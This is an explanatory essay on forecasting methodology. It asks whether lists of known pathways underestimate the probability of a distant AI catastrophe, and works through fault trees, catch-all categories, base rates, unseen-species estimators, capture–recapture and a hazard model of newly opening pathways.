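# Do lists of known pathways underestimate long-range AI outcomes?

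## Estimating a distant outcome from its parts or as a whole

Forecasters can estimate the probability of a common event, such as a car accident, from how often it has happened. For an event that has never happened and may be decades away, they have two main ways to estimate the probability. In a bottom-up estimate, or enumeration, they list pathways (specific ways the outcome could come about), give each a probability and combine them. In a top-down estimate, they derive the probability of the outcome as a whole from past frequencies or trends, without naming pathways. One argument against enumerations is that they are too low because they leave out pathways nobody has thought of, and that the shortfall grows with the horizon, the length of time a forecast covers.

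An AI-related catastrophe by 2100 is a typical distant outcome. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which puts forecasting questions to AI experts, experienced forecasters and the general public, asked about its probability in May and June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the survey's write-up, defines the event as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert puts the probability at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. If AI remains a capable assistant, the figures are 0.08%, 1% and 2%. A forecaster could check the 10% by combining estimates for individual pathways or by looking for a comparable case in the past.

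### Lists, catalogues and fault trees

The simplest enumeration starts from a list of scenarios. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans into five classes. Four cover events in which a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself intends to kill, and the fifth covers events without such an intent.

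Catalogues of threat models (descriptions of who or what could cause harm, and how) are longer and less orderly. Their compilers draw on literature reviews, workshops, earlier taxonomies, reported incidents, legislation and government policies, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025). A catalogue becomes an enumeration only when someone assigns probabilities to the entries and combines them. Researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland came closer to this by asking 272 experts to evaluate 24 AI risks. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that the experts saw a one-in-five chance that within five years AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that could kill millions.

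Many lists of pathways are never combined into an overall probability, and are not meant to be. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) trace several routes to extinction, collapse or permanent loss of human control but decline to estimate a probability. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* reviews methods that use a handful of plausible futures to test strategies. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend using AI forecasts in a similar way, much as defence planners prepare for contingencies they consider unlikely. A missing scenario can leave such a plan without a response to something important, but it cannot make a total probability too low when nobody has computed one.

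Engineers have the most developed form of enumeration, the fault tree. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, describe the method for NASA. The analyst names an undesired "top event", such as the failure of a main engine, and works back to the combinations of smaller events that could cause it. Two kinds of junction, or gate, connect the events:

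- Under an AND gate, every input must occur. A leak of hydrazine, a rocket fuel, ends in an explosion only if the leak starts, is large enough and meets a source of ignition. The analyst multiplies the probabilities, taking each one as conditional on the events before it.
- Under an OR gate, any one input is enough. No current reaches a point on a wire if either of two switches in series is open, or if the supply is dead.

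The engineer's version of a pathway is a "minimal cut set", a group of basic events that together are enough to cause the top event, with no unnecessary events included. Analysts usually compute the probability of each cut set and add up the probabilities.

AI forecasts have the same structure. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) writes the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment as p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄. Here p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, and p₂ is the chance that it then takes over. Humanity survives a takeover only if the AI is well aligned and accepts correction, and p₃ and p₄ cover the two ways this can fail. Each product is an AND gate, and the plus sign is an OR gate. The factor (1 − p₃) in the second product means the two paths cannot both occur, so their probabilities can be added without double counting.

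Other authors rely mainly on either AND gates or OR gates. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Joseph Carlsmith's model, in which six conditions must all hold for power-seeking AI to cause an existential catastrophe, with Nate Soares's, in which any of several conditions is enough. Leaving out a route under an OR gate makes the estimate too low, while leaving out a condition under an AND gate makes it too high. *Some conceptual highlights from disjunctive scenarios* accepts critics' point that very specific AI scenarios are less likely because every detail must hold, and responds with paths of the form "A or B or C".

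In their fault-tree handbook, Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that the faults in a tree "are not exhaustive" and cover only those the analyst judges realistic. One of their ground rules is not to model errors in which a person does something unforeseen, because that would mean considering "an almost unlimited scope of actions". They also treat a top-event probability of one in a billion or less as fictitious, a sign that the analyst has missed more likely routes to the event.

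A common remedy is to add a catch-all category, such as "all other" or "none of the above", for whatever the list does not name. Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, included an entry for "The unexpected" in its list of potential precursors of existential risk. Four forecasters gave it 30%, 20%, 20% and 15%, which the group aggregated to 21%. One comment proposed finding a base rate by asking which past catastrophes would have counted as surprises. This would use a top-down estimate for the part that a bottom-up estimate leaves out.

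### Reference classes and trends

A top-down estimate usually begins with a reference class, a set of past cases that the forecaster considers similar to the one in question. The base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that class. *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes* counts 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, a rate of about 2% a year. For events that killed 10%, the rate is about 0.2% a year. If the 0.2% rate stays constant and the years are independent, the chance of at least one such event from 2027 to the end of 2100 is 1 − 0.998⁷⁴, or about 14%.

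That is close to the expert panel's median forecast of a 15% chance of catastrophe from any cause by 2100, assuming rapid AI progress, though the two definitions of catastrophe differ slightly. But the historical class contains no AI catastrophes, so the forecaster still has to decide how much of the 14% to attribute to AI, or whether AI adds to it.

Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, looks for reference classes closer to the question of whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) will cause human extinction. One class covers species that encountered a newly capable species, as large animals encountered humans; their weighted average extinction rate is 6.69%. Another covers recognised threats to human survival, such as asteroids and engineered pandemics, for which the corresponding average is 0.00539%. The starting estimate for extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000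 to 1 in 6, depending on how one chooses and combines the classes.

Trends are useful for forecasting when the outcome is a level that some quantity will reach. Sarma and colleagues describe models that project when AGI will arrive from trends in processing power, hardware investment and training compute. The central estimate from these models and prediction markets is now in the 2030s. A forecaster who extends such a trend does not need to know which technique will sustain it.

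### Combining the pathways

Suppose a forecaster lists n pathways with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and suppose they are independent, so that the occurrence of one does not change the probability of another. The outcome fails to happen only if every pathway fails. The chance of that is the product of the terms (1 − pᵢ), so the probability of the outcome is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ), or 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ) for short.

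Suppose a forecaster lists five pathways to an AI catastrophe and gives each a probability of 2%. The total is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. Aware that the list may be incomplete, the forecaster adds a catch-all for everything unlisted and gives it 2%, the same as one listed pathway. This raises the total to 1 − 0.98⁶, or 11.4%. If there are in fact eight pathways the forecaster has not thought of, each with a probability of 1%, the true total is 1 − 0.98⁵ × 0.99⁸, or 16.6%.

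Completeness is the share of the outcome's true probability that the listed pathways cover, here 9.6 out of 16.6, or 58%. The undercount is the true probability minus the enumeration's total, which is 7.0 percentage points without the catch-all and 5.2 with it. To close the gap, the catch-all would have needed to be 7.7%, the combined probability of the eight missing pathways. Each missing pathway is half as likely as any listed one, but the eight together are more likely than any three listed pathways combined.

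Real pathways are rarely independent. An AI-designed biological weapon released during a world war, for instance, belongs under AI, biological weapons and war. According to *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, one cannot simply tally the arguments for an outcome, because their assumptions almost always overlap. In the example, the combined probability would be 10%, the plain sum, if the five pathways excluded one another, and 2% if they always occurred together.

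A shared precondition falls between these extremes. Suppose all 13 pathways require rapid AI progress, which has a probability of 20%, and are independent once it occurs. Each listed pathway must then have a 10% probability given rapid progress to keep its overall probability at 2%, and each unlisted one must have 5% to stay at 1%. The probability that at least one pathway occurs is 8.2% for the five listed and 12.2% for all 13, so the undercount without a catch-all shrinks from 7.0 points to 4.0. Correlation between pathways makes omissions matter less because the missing pathways tend to occur in the same futures as the listed ones.

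Within a single pathway, by contrast, positive correlation between steps raises the probability that all of them succeed. If two steps each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that both succeed is 1% if they are independent and 10% if success at one guarantees success at the other. Drawing on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) find in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that most current models assume independence, though the assumption is rarely justified. For instance, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it evade detection. Modelling these correlations is laborious because the number of pairs to consider grows quickly, from 10 with five parameters to 45 with ten.

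Harms can also combine to cause a catastrophe that none of them would cause alone. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes an "accumulative" route, in which smaller AI-induced harms gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. A forecaster who assessed each harm separately could correctly judge every one too small to cause a catastrophe and still miss this pathway.

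### What the argument claims

A list with items missing, a total that is too low, and a forecast that proved wrong are easy to confuse. A list can omit eight pathways and still yield the right total if the catch-all is large enough or the forecaster has overrated the named pathways. Five listed pathways at 3.6% each, with no catch-all, give a total of 16.7%, almost exactly the true figure in the example. Conversely, a forecaster could name all 13 pathways, give each half its true probability, and get a total of only 8.6%.

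A single outcome also can't show whether a total was too low. An event with a true probability of 16.6% fails to happen about five times in six. If it does happen, and by a route nobody listed, then the list was incomplete, but this is little evidence that the total was too low. Detecting an undercount requires many forecasts, and a finding that events given about a 10% chance happen clearly more than 10% of the time.

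Critch and Tsimerman's five classes leave no logical gaps, and adding a catch-all makes any list exhaustive. The philosopher Leonard Dung argues in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe* that this does not help, because forecasters must consider a scenario concretely enough for it to affect their estimate. They cannot do that for a catch-all, which by definition contains whatever they failed to consider.

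With these distinctions in place, the argument that enumerations underestimate distant outcomes has five premises:

1. Lists of pathways to a distant outcome omit some of the pathways.
2. The omitted share of the outcome's probability grows with the horizon.
3. People do not make up for the omission in the catch-all.
4. No other error inflates the total enough to offset the shortfall.
5. Omitted pathways mostly lead to the outcome and do not prevent it.

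Let L be the true combined probability of the listed pathways and U that of the unlisted ones. Let l be the forecaster's figure for the listed pathways and c the catch-all for the rest. If the two groups are independent, the estimate is too low exactly when (1 − l)(1 − c) is greater than (1 − L)(1 − U). Premise 1 amounts to U being above zero. Premise 3 is that c is below U, which is enough for an undercount if the forecaster has got the listed pathways right. Jackson and colleagues report a similar worry from the workshop, that many current methods may in effect produce lower bounds if the chosen scenarios capture only a fraction of the risk.

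Premise 2 requires lists to cover a smaller share of the risk at longer horizons. A growing undercount in percentage points isn't enough to show this, because the undercount would grow with the total risk even if lists stayed equally complete. For example, a list that covers 60% of the risk would miss 0.4 points of a 1% risk by 2030 and 4 points of a 10% risk by 2100.

Whether people make the catch-all large enough is a psychological question. The evidence ranges from an experiment with fault trees for a car that will not start to a survey of AI risk in which "other scenarios" had the highest median. Premise 4 concerns l. Forecasters may overrate the pathways they name, count overlapping ones twice, or unpack a general description into the specific cases it contains and then give those cases more total probability than they gave the whole. Any of these errors could push l far enough above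 L to cancel the underestimate caused by omitted pathways or turn it into an overestimate.

Premise 5 is there because a forecaster can also overlook ways for the outcome not to happen. An unforeseen safeguard would make the listed pathways less likely than they seemed, which would lower L. Dung makes this point about the opposite method, which lists "survival stories" and multiplies the probabilities that each fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If four stories each have a 50% chance of failing, the chance of catastrophe is 6.25%, and adding an equally promising fifth story that had been overlooked would halve it. Lists of survival stories therefore tend to give an upper bound on the risk, while lists of "destruction stories" tend to give a lower bound.

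People who make this argument often add that top-down estimates avoid the problem, because a historical death toll includes the victims of causes that nobody at the time had foreseen, so a base rate already accounts for surprises. The five premises do not imply this claim. It also requires a reference class in which surprises were about as frequent and as deadly as they will be in the case being estimated. Freitas-Groff acknowledges the complaint that the method ends in "reference-class tennis", with each side picking the class that suits it, but replies that some classes are more plausible than others and that their spread is informative. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* goes further and denies that animal extinctions, the industrial revolution or deadly accidents reveal anything about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of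 it. If that is right, a list of AI risks could be badly incomplete and there might still be no suitable base rate to replace it.

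## How much a list leaves out, and why the gap grows with time

A forecaster can divide AI catastrophes into those that somebody intended and those that nobody did. This is a partition, meaning that the classes do not overlap and together cover every case. A list of mechanisms, such as an engineered pandemic, an attack on power grids and a war started by mistake, may be incomplete, because nothing in it shows whether other mechanisms exist. Premise 1, that lists omit pathways, is about mechanisms, so a partition does not refute it.

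### Partitions and lists

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, classify AI harms to society as a whole with a decision tree of five yes-or-no questions:

1. Is one unified group, such as a company or a military, mainly accountable for the technology? If not, the harm belongs to Type 1, diffusion of responsibility.
2. Did the creators expect a major impact on society? If not, it is Type 2, "bigger than expected", as when a research prototype leaks from a laboratory.
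3. Did they expect a substantial risk to society? If not, it is Type 3, "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend the AI to harm anyone? If not, it is Type 4, willful indifference, such as pollution that a company accepts as a side effect of making money.
5. Were they acting for a state? If not, it is Type 5, criminal weaponization. If so, it is Type 6, state weaponization.

Since each question has only two answers, every harm falls into one of the six types. Critch and Russell take the principle from fault trees, which cover all cases as long as the branches at every junction do. They add that a taxonomy can cover all cases without being useful, as it would if it sorted harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number. They chose accountability because it points to places to look for new risks and to policies that might help. They think an earlier taxonomy by Roman Yampolskiy had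 a gap because it relied on the assumption that the creators of an AI system share one intention. Type 1 covers the cases without a single responsible creator.

A forecaster asked for the probability of Type 1 would naturally start with the two stories that Critch and Russell tell about it. In one, employers screen out job applicants with an algorithm that predicts who will be arrested, and police use it to decide whom to investigate. The people it flags struggle to find work, more of them turn to theft, and their arrests confirm the prediction. In the other, fully automated companies trade mainly with one another and gradually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that humans need. A forecaster who gives each story 1% and stops there gets about 2% for Type 1. That figure leaves out any other way diffuse responsibility could end in disaster, just as a plain list would. The problem is worse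 for Type 2, because it consists of harms from technology whose creators expected no major impact.

In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson (2021) say that someone who becomes aware of a new possibility either expands the set of possibilities or refines one already in it. A tenant who has considered only whether the rent will rise expands the set on realising that the landlord might sell the flat. If the tenant then notices that interest rates matter too, they refine the set by splitting each existing possibility into finer ones. Under a partition, every discovery is a refinement. A new mechanism can't add a seventh type to Critch and Russell's six, but it can make one of the six more likely than the forecaster thought. Steele and Stefánsson call the unnamed remainder inside a class a "local catch-all". A partition therefore replaces one large catch-all with several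 smaller ones.

The partition can still help, because smaller catch-alls prompt the forecaster to search in places a free list might skip, and because a class may have its own historical record. For example, a forecaster could look up how often widely used products turned out worse than their makers expected, and use that rate for Type 3 without naming any mechanism. But the estimate for the class would then be top-down, and the partition would only have divided up the question.

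### Estimating the missing share from a sample

Statisticians can estimate the unseen part of a collection from the part they have seen. The method goes back to the wartime code-breaking of Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Suppose an analyst has sorted 200 incidents into kinds, and 18 of those kinds have appeared exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is 18/200, or 9%.

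An incident would have surprised someone who had seen only the other 199 if none of those was of the same kind. This is true of 18 of the 200 incidents, the ones whose kind occurred only once.

Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes (2025), in *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion*, prove that the estimate is accurate for large samples, however many kinds there are. Their bound on the average squared error is 5/(n − 2) for n cases, and they cite Robbins's sharper bound of 1/n. With 200 cases, Robbins's bound allows a typical error of about 7 percentage points, so the true figure could be 3% or 15% rather than the estimated 9%.

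The method has been applied to AI, though not to catastrophes. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) ask how long a developer should test an AI agent before its unseen failures become rare enough. They used about 5,000 sessions in which agents wrote code for real users, had a language model describe the failures, and grouped the descriptions into 538 kinds. Then they simulated testing by drawing sessions at random. At the start every failure is new, so the chance that the next session reveals a new kind equals the overall failure rate, about 15%. As testing continued, this chance fell slowly to below 10%. With their refinement of Good–Turing, which lets the developer check the result at any time, it took 3,045 sessions on average to certify that the chance was below 10%.

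These numbers depend on what counts as a kind. If failures were sorted into only two broad kinds, testers would have seen both within a few dozen sessions and the unseen share would be zero, as with the partition. If every failure is its own kind, the unseen share never falls, and Li and colleagues use this case to stress-test their method. They suggest counting a failure as new only if the fixes already in place would not have stopped it. A forecaster could define pathways in the same way, so a second engineered virus would not count as a new pathway if the precautions against the first would also contain it.

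The larger difficulty with distant AI outcomes is that there is no sample of AI catastrophes to sort. A forecaster could use minor incidents as a stand-in, but Chatterjee and colleagues require that the cases be independent draws from one unchanging distribution, and small failures of today's systems do not come from the same distribution as the catastrophes of 2080. Li and colleagues can correct for a difference between test and deployment if the tester knows how much more common each task is in one than in the other. They call the problem "hopeless" if the chance of a new failure could change arbitrarily from one moment to the next, because past draws would then carry no information about the next one. Their method also ignores severity, so it would not account for a failure that is too rare to appear in any feasible sample but could do more damage than all the others together.

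The sample must also come from open observation, since tests for risks already on a list will seldom reveal new ones. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 test for risks defined in advance, while only two look for risks nobody had anticipated. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) proposes a stricter measure that also counts situations a system has met too rarely to handle reliably. By that measure, every pathway to an event that has never happened is a blind spot, even if it is on the list.

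A classical formula can use a sample to forecast how many new kinds will appear, but it becomes unstable over long horizons. In the 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet, who had spent two years catching butterflies in Malaya, asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species a return trip would bring. In *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, Eriksson (2026) classifies such forecasts by r, the ratio of future cases to past ones. The formula multiplies the number of species seen once by r, subtracts the number seen twice multiplied by r², adds the number seen three times multiplied by r³, and so on. It works well up to r = 1, a return trip as long as the first. At r = 5, each species seen three times adds 125 to the forecast and each species seen four times subtracts 625, so catching one more butterfly of a species seen three times lowers the forecast by 750 species.

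Better estimators can predict further ahead, but only up to a multiple of the sample size that grows with the logarithm of that size. *Dualizing Le Cam's method for functional estimation* (2019) describes this limit as the best possible. The natural logarithm of 200 is about 5 and that of 2,000 is less than 8, so a record ten times as long does little to increase the multiple. To predict beyond the limit, the analyst has to assume something about the kinds not yet seen. Eriksson, like earlier statisticians, assumes a power law, a particular pattern of ever rarer kinds. If the 200 incidents fell into 60 kinds, 18 of them seen once, his formula predicts about 135 new kinds in the next 10,000 incidents, but that figure depends as much on the assumed pattern as on the 200 incidents.

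None of this supports premise 2. If the mix of incidents stays the same, about 9% of the incidents in any future decade will be of kinds missing from today's list. More of these kinds will appear over time, but their share of incidents will not grow.

### Comparing two lists

Another method needs only two lists and no record of past cases. Suppose two teams independently list pathways to the same outcome. One team names 40, the other names 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The first team has found 20 of the second team's 30, or two thirds. If those 30 are a fair sample of all pathways, the first team's 40 are also two thirds of the total, which is therefore 60. Together the teams have named 50 different pathways (40 + 30 − 20), so 10 are missing from both lists.

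This is capture–recapture, which ecologists use to count animals and epidemiologists to count people who are hard to find. *Population Size Estimation From Capture-Recapture Studies Using shinyrecap* describes a common version: researchers hand out a memorable gift, such as a bright bracelet, and ask in a later survey who received one. The calculation has four requirements, and all of them cause trouble when the population consists of pathways:

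- The population must not change between the surveys. New pathways may open at any time.
- Researchers must recognise a repeat when they see one. Two teams may describe one pathway in different words, or two pathways in the same words.
- Every member must be equally likely to turn up. Pathways that feature in novels and films come to mind more easily than obscure ones.
- Turning up in one survey must not affect the chance of turning up in the other.

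The last requirement is violated if both teams have read the same books, because a pathway on one list is then more likely to be on the other. The extra overlap makes the estimated total too small. *Mapping and population size estimates of people who inject drugs in Afghanistan* states the general rule that positive dependence between surveys makes the estimate of the unseen population too low, and negative dependence makes it too high.

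The error has no upper limit. Suppose the literature on AI risk contains 60 pathways, and each team picks its entries from that literature at random. Lists of 40 and 30 will then share 20 on average, and the calculation gives 60, as before. The result would be the same whether the literature was complete or missed another 200 pathways that no author had described, because the method measures the size of the literature.

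Two lists alone cannot reveal the dependence between them. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes the same problem in medicine, where the hospital doctors who enter a diagnosis in one database often also report the case to others, and it recommends using at least three sources. For pathways, the most useful third list would be a record of what actually went wrong. In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) compared two ways of listing hazards at a clinic for patients on blood thinners, and they could check both against risks identified in retrospect. Reactor engineers can check the completeness of their studies against accidents, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have only more lists, such as the published AI risk frameworks, and the people who write those read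 one another's work.

Even with a correct count of the missing pathways, we would not know how much probability they hold. If 10 out of 60 pathways are missing, that is 17% of the pathways, but they hold about 9% of the probability if each is half as likely as a listed one, and 38% if each is three times as likely. There is some reason to expect the missing ones to be less likely, since people tend to think of the most likely dangers first, but a pathway may also be missing because it depends on something nobody has invented yet.

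### A model of the growing gap

The best reason to believe premise 2 is that some pathways do not exist yet. A list of ways to rob a bank written in 1950 could have been complete for that year and still have omitted the theft of online passwords. The longer the horizon, the more time there is for new pathways to open and lead to the outcome.

A simple model makes this precise. Its numbers are for illustration and are not estimates of any actual risk. Let the hazard of a pathway be the rate per decade at which it leads to the outcome, as long as the outcome has not yet happened. For small values this is close to the probability per decade. The model has three ingredients:

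- The listed pathways have a constant combined hazard H.
- New pathways, absent from the list, open at a rate of λ per decade.
- Each new pathway has a hazard h from the moment it opens.

Over a horizon of T decades the listed pathways accumulate a hazard of HT. The new pathways start at zero. After s decades λs of them have opened on average, with a combined hazard of λhs. This rises in a straight line to λhT at the end of the period, so its average over the period is λhT/2 and its total is λhT²/2. The unlisted share of the accumulated hazard is therefore

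(λhT²/2) / (HT + λhT²/2) = λhT / (2H + λhT).

Suppose H = 0.05, λ = 2 and h = 0.01. The listed pathways then have a combined risk of about 5% per decade, and two new pathways open every decade, each with a risk of about 1% per decade. The unlisted share is 0.02/0.12, or 17%, after one decade and 0.10/0.20, or 50%, after five. A forecaster who assesses the listed pathways correctly but adds no catch-all would estimate a probability of 4.9% over one decade, when the true figure is 5.8%, and 22% over five decades, when the true figure is 39%.

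The result depends on the ratio of λh, the hazard that new pathways add each decade, to H, the hazard per decade from listed pathways. Unlisted pathways account for half of the accumulated hazard after T = 2H/λh decades, which is five decades here. If the listed pathways were four times as dangerous, with H = 0.2, the unlisted share after five decades would be only 20%. Forecasters who already see a high near-term risk therefore have less reason to worry about pathways that may open later.

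In the model, the list is also complete on the day the forecaster writes it. If it instead already omits pathways with a combined hazard of 0.01, the unlisted share is 29% at one decade and 55% at five. Such omissions matter most at short horizons, where few new pathways have had time to open. A forecaster who redraws the list every ten years and looks only one decade ahead keeps the unlisted share at or below 17%. Redrawing helps with decisions that can wait, but not with those that need a numerical 50-year forecast today.

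### When the share stops growing

New pathways may stop opening, and existing ones may close or become less dangerous. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time while keeping the other numbers the same.

| Assumption | Unlisted share, 1 decade | Unlisted share, 5 decades | Limit at very long horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pathways keep opening and stay open | 17% | 50% | 100% |
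| Only four new pathways can ever open | 17% | 39% | 44% |
| New pathways close after a decade on average, listed ones stay open | 13% | 24% | 29% |
| All pathways close after a decade on average | 19% | 62% | 100% |
| General protections halve every hazard each decade | 15% | 34% | 37% |

If the pool of possible pathways is finite, the gap grows more slowly over time and eventually stops growing. The pool may be limited because there are only so many physical ways to kill a tenth of humanity within five years, even if many technologies could set one of them off. Whether the pool is small depends again on what counts as one pathway. A broad entry such as "a pathogen spreads worldwide" already covers many inventions that have yet to be made, so a list of such entries will go out of date slowly.

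Closing old pathways can raise or lower the share of risk that a list leaves out. If society deals with each new danger within a decade or so while the listed ones persist, the unlisted share levels off below 30%. If the listed dangers close too, today's list goes out of date, and after five decades 62% of the accumulated hazard comes from pathways not on it. The list's error is still smaller in that case because the total risk is much lower. The true probability over five decades is 12% instead of 39%, and the list underestimates it by 7 percentage points instead of 17.

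Some protections work against pathways that nobody has named. A food reserve helps after a failed harvest, whatever its cause, and a reliable way to shut down AI systems helps against many kinds of malfunction. If such protections steadily improve, they lower all hazards together, and most of the danger falls in the early decades, when few new pathways have opened. In that case, the unlisted share rises for a while but stays below 37%.

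Premise 2 therefore needs evidence about the world. To defend it for AI, someone needs reason to believe that dangerous pathways will open faster than people can close them or build general protections against them. Rapid technical progress is one such reason, but it also helps people close pathways faster, and the model doesn't show which effect is larger.

### Reasoning about possibilities nobody has thought of

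Karl Popper gave an argument for why forecasters cannot list future pathways. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, that nobody can scientifically predict what people will learn later, and that nobody can therefore predict the course of history. The second step is nearly a matter of logic, because predicting a discovery in full detail would require making it.

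Popper's argument supports premise 2 for any pathway that depends on knowledge people do not yet have. But it applies only to the content of discoveries. A forecaster can be confident that chemists will synthesise new toxic compounds in the next decade, and even estimate how many, without being able to name one. In the model, the argument rules out listing the new pathways but not estimating λ and h. Popper himself allowed for predictions of what will happen under given conditions.

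The philosopher Kyle Stanford makes a related argument about the present in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). He contends that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that the evidence of their day supported about as well as the ones they accepted, and his main cases are nineteenth-century theories of heredity. Votsis, in a review of the book, calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives. Konstantinou, in a 2022 seminar handout, traces the worry to the physicist Pierre Duhem, who asked, "Shall we ever dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable?" Stanford's target is eliminative inference, in which one accepts a conclusion because all its competitors have failed. A forecaster who examines ten pathways, finds each one blocked and concludes that the outcome will not happen is making the same kind of inference.

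Stanford's argument bears on premise 1. According to *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?*, he traces the failures to the way human minds work, which gives no reason to expect them to be worse at longer horizons. Critics reply that science as a whole may think of an alternative even when individual scientists don't, an objection Ruhmkorff (2011) discusses in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*. In forecasting, this is a reason to pool many people's lists. How much pooling helps depends on how differently those people think, and the example of the two teams shows that people who have read the same material can agree closely and miss the same things.

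Rival theories exclude one another, so a single overlooked theory, if true, makes the accepted theory false. Pathways to an outcome instead each add to its probability, so including an overlooked pathway with a probability of 0.1% raises a total of 10% to about 10.1%. Stanford's cases from the history of science may show that people regularly overlook serious possibilities, but they don't show how probable those possibilities are, which a forecaster also needs to know.

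Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) hold that people cannot judge the probability of possibilities they have never imagined. Steele and Stefánsson partly agree. They argue that a catch-all meant to cover every other way the world might be has no clear meaning for the person using it, because nobody can grasp all of those possibilities. They propose a "subjective catch-all", which covers only the possibilities that a person suspects they have left out and may later be able to name.

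People already use such catch-all categories in everyday decisions. Someone deciding whether to cycle to work may consider the chance of "some unusual road incident" without thinking of collisions or swooping magpies, and can still judge how likely it is from past journeys. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that people can similarly learn from experience which situations tend to hold surprises. The signs are novelty and complexity, and radical technological change has both. One of their examples is a plan to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. A policymaker might favour the plan in every scenario anyone has described and still reject it, because earlier large-scale technologies had harmful effects that nobody had foreseen. Rejecting it is rational if the catch-all is probable enough and bad enough.

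Steele and Stefánsson also offer a test of whether a catch-all is large enough, which they call Awareness Reflection. If people expect to become aware of more possibilities, and expect nothing else about their information or judgment to change, their probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to have afterwards. Suppose a forecaster's total is 10%, and the forecaster thinks another month of searching for pathways is equally likely to leave it at 10% or raise it to 16%. The expected total is 13%, so the forecaster should say 13% now. A forecaster who stays at 10% would accept bets today that they expect to consider bad in a month, and Steele and Stefánsson show that a bookmaker could exploit this.

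The principle can justify lowering an estimate as well as raising it. A forecaster who expects the search to uncover as many safeguards as dangers may have no reason to change the total, and one who expects mostly safeguards should lower it. The principle doesn't cover how to revise an estimate after a real surprise. Steele and Stefánsson argue that no general rule exists for that case, because a newly discovered possibility can rightly change how likely the old ones seem. To apply the principle, forecasters need some idea of how their totals tend to change as their lists get longer, which they could get by recording their estimates before and after each round of searching.

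## How people judge the "all other" category

According to Premise 3, people give the catch-all too little probability. Testing this directly would require knowing how much probability it should have, and for most outcomes nobody knows. Psychologists avoid this problem by giving two groups the same question with different lists. If only the first group's list names a particular cause, the second group's catch-all should be larger by the probability the first group gave that cause. If the difference is smaller than that, the list has influenced the answers.

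### A car that will not start

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the best-known experiment of this kind, which dates from 1978. The researchers showed college students a fault tree of reasons why a car might fail to start and delay a trip by at least a minute. The full tree had six named branches: battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. Most of these split into more specific causes, such as corroded terminals or lights left on. The seventh branch was "All Other Problems", and the instructions warned that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". Students estimated how many of every 100 delays each branch caused.

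Two more groups each saw a tree with three named branches removed. The 93 students who saw the full tree gave the starting system 19.5%, ignition 14.4%, mischief 5.1% and "all other" 7.8%. Students whose tree lacked the starting, ignition and mischief branches should therefore have given "all other" the sum of these figures, 46.8%, but they gave it 14.0%. The researchers also tested professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

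| Who judged | Branches removed | "All other" on the full tree | "All other" on the pruned tree | Figure consistent with the full tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Students gave most of the missing branches' probability to the branches that remained. When the starting, ignition and mischief branches were missing, students raised the battery's share from 26.4% to 43.2% and the fuel system's from 19.3% to 30.9%. They added only 6 of the missing branches' 39 percentage points to the "all other" category.

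Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. That seems a little harsh, since on the same pruned tree the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing probability to the catch-all, compared with 16% for the students. But only 13 mechanics judged the full tree and 16 the pruned one, so the comparison is rough. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also finds that people who knew more about the subject were less biased by the pruning, though they too failed to adjust completely.

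The students were dividing up 100 delays that had already happened. Any delays they didn't assign to "all other" had to go to another branch, so neglecting that category could not make the total too low. The same is true of a forecaster who settles on a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe and then divides the 10% among pathways. An undercount can arise only if the forecaster gets the total by adding up estimates for each pathway. A second experiment by the same researchers comes closer to that case. People who saw a pruned tree gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start than people who saw the full tree.

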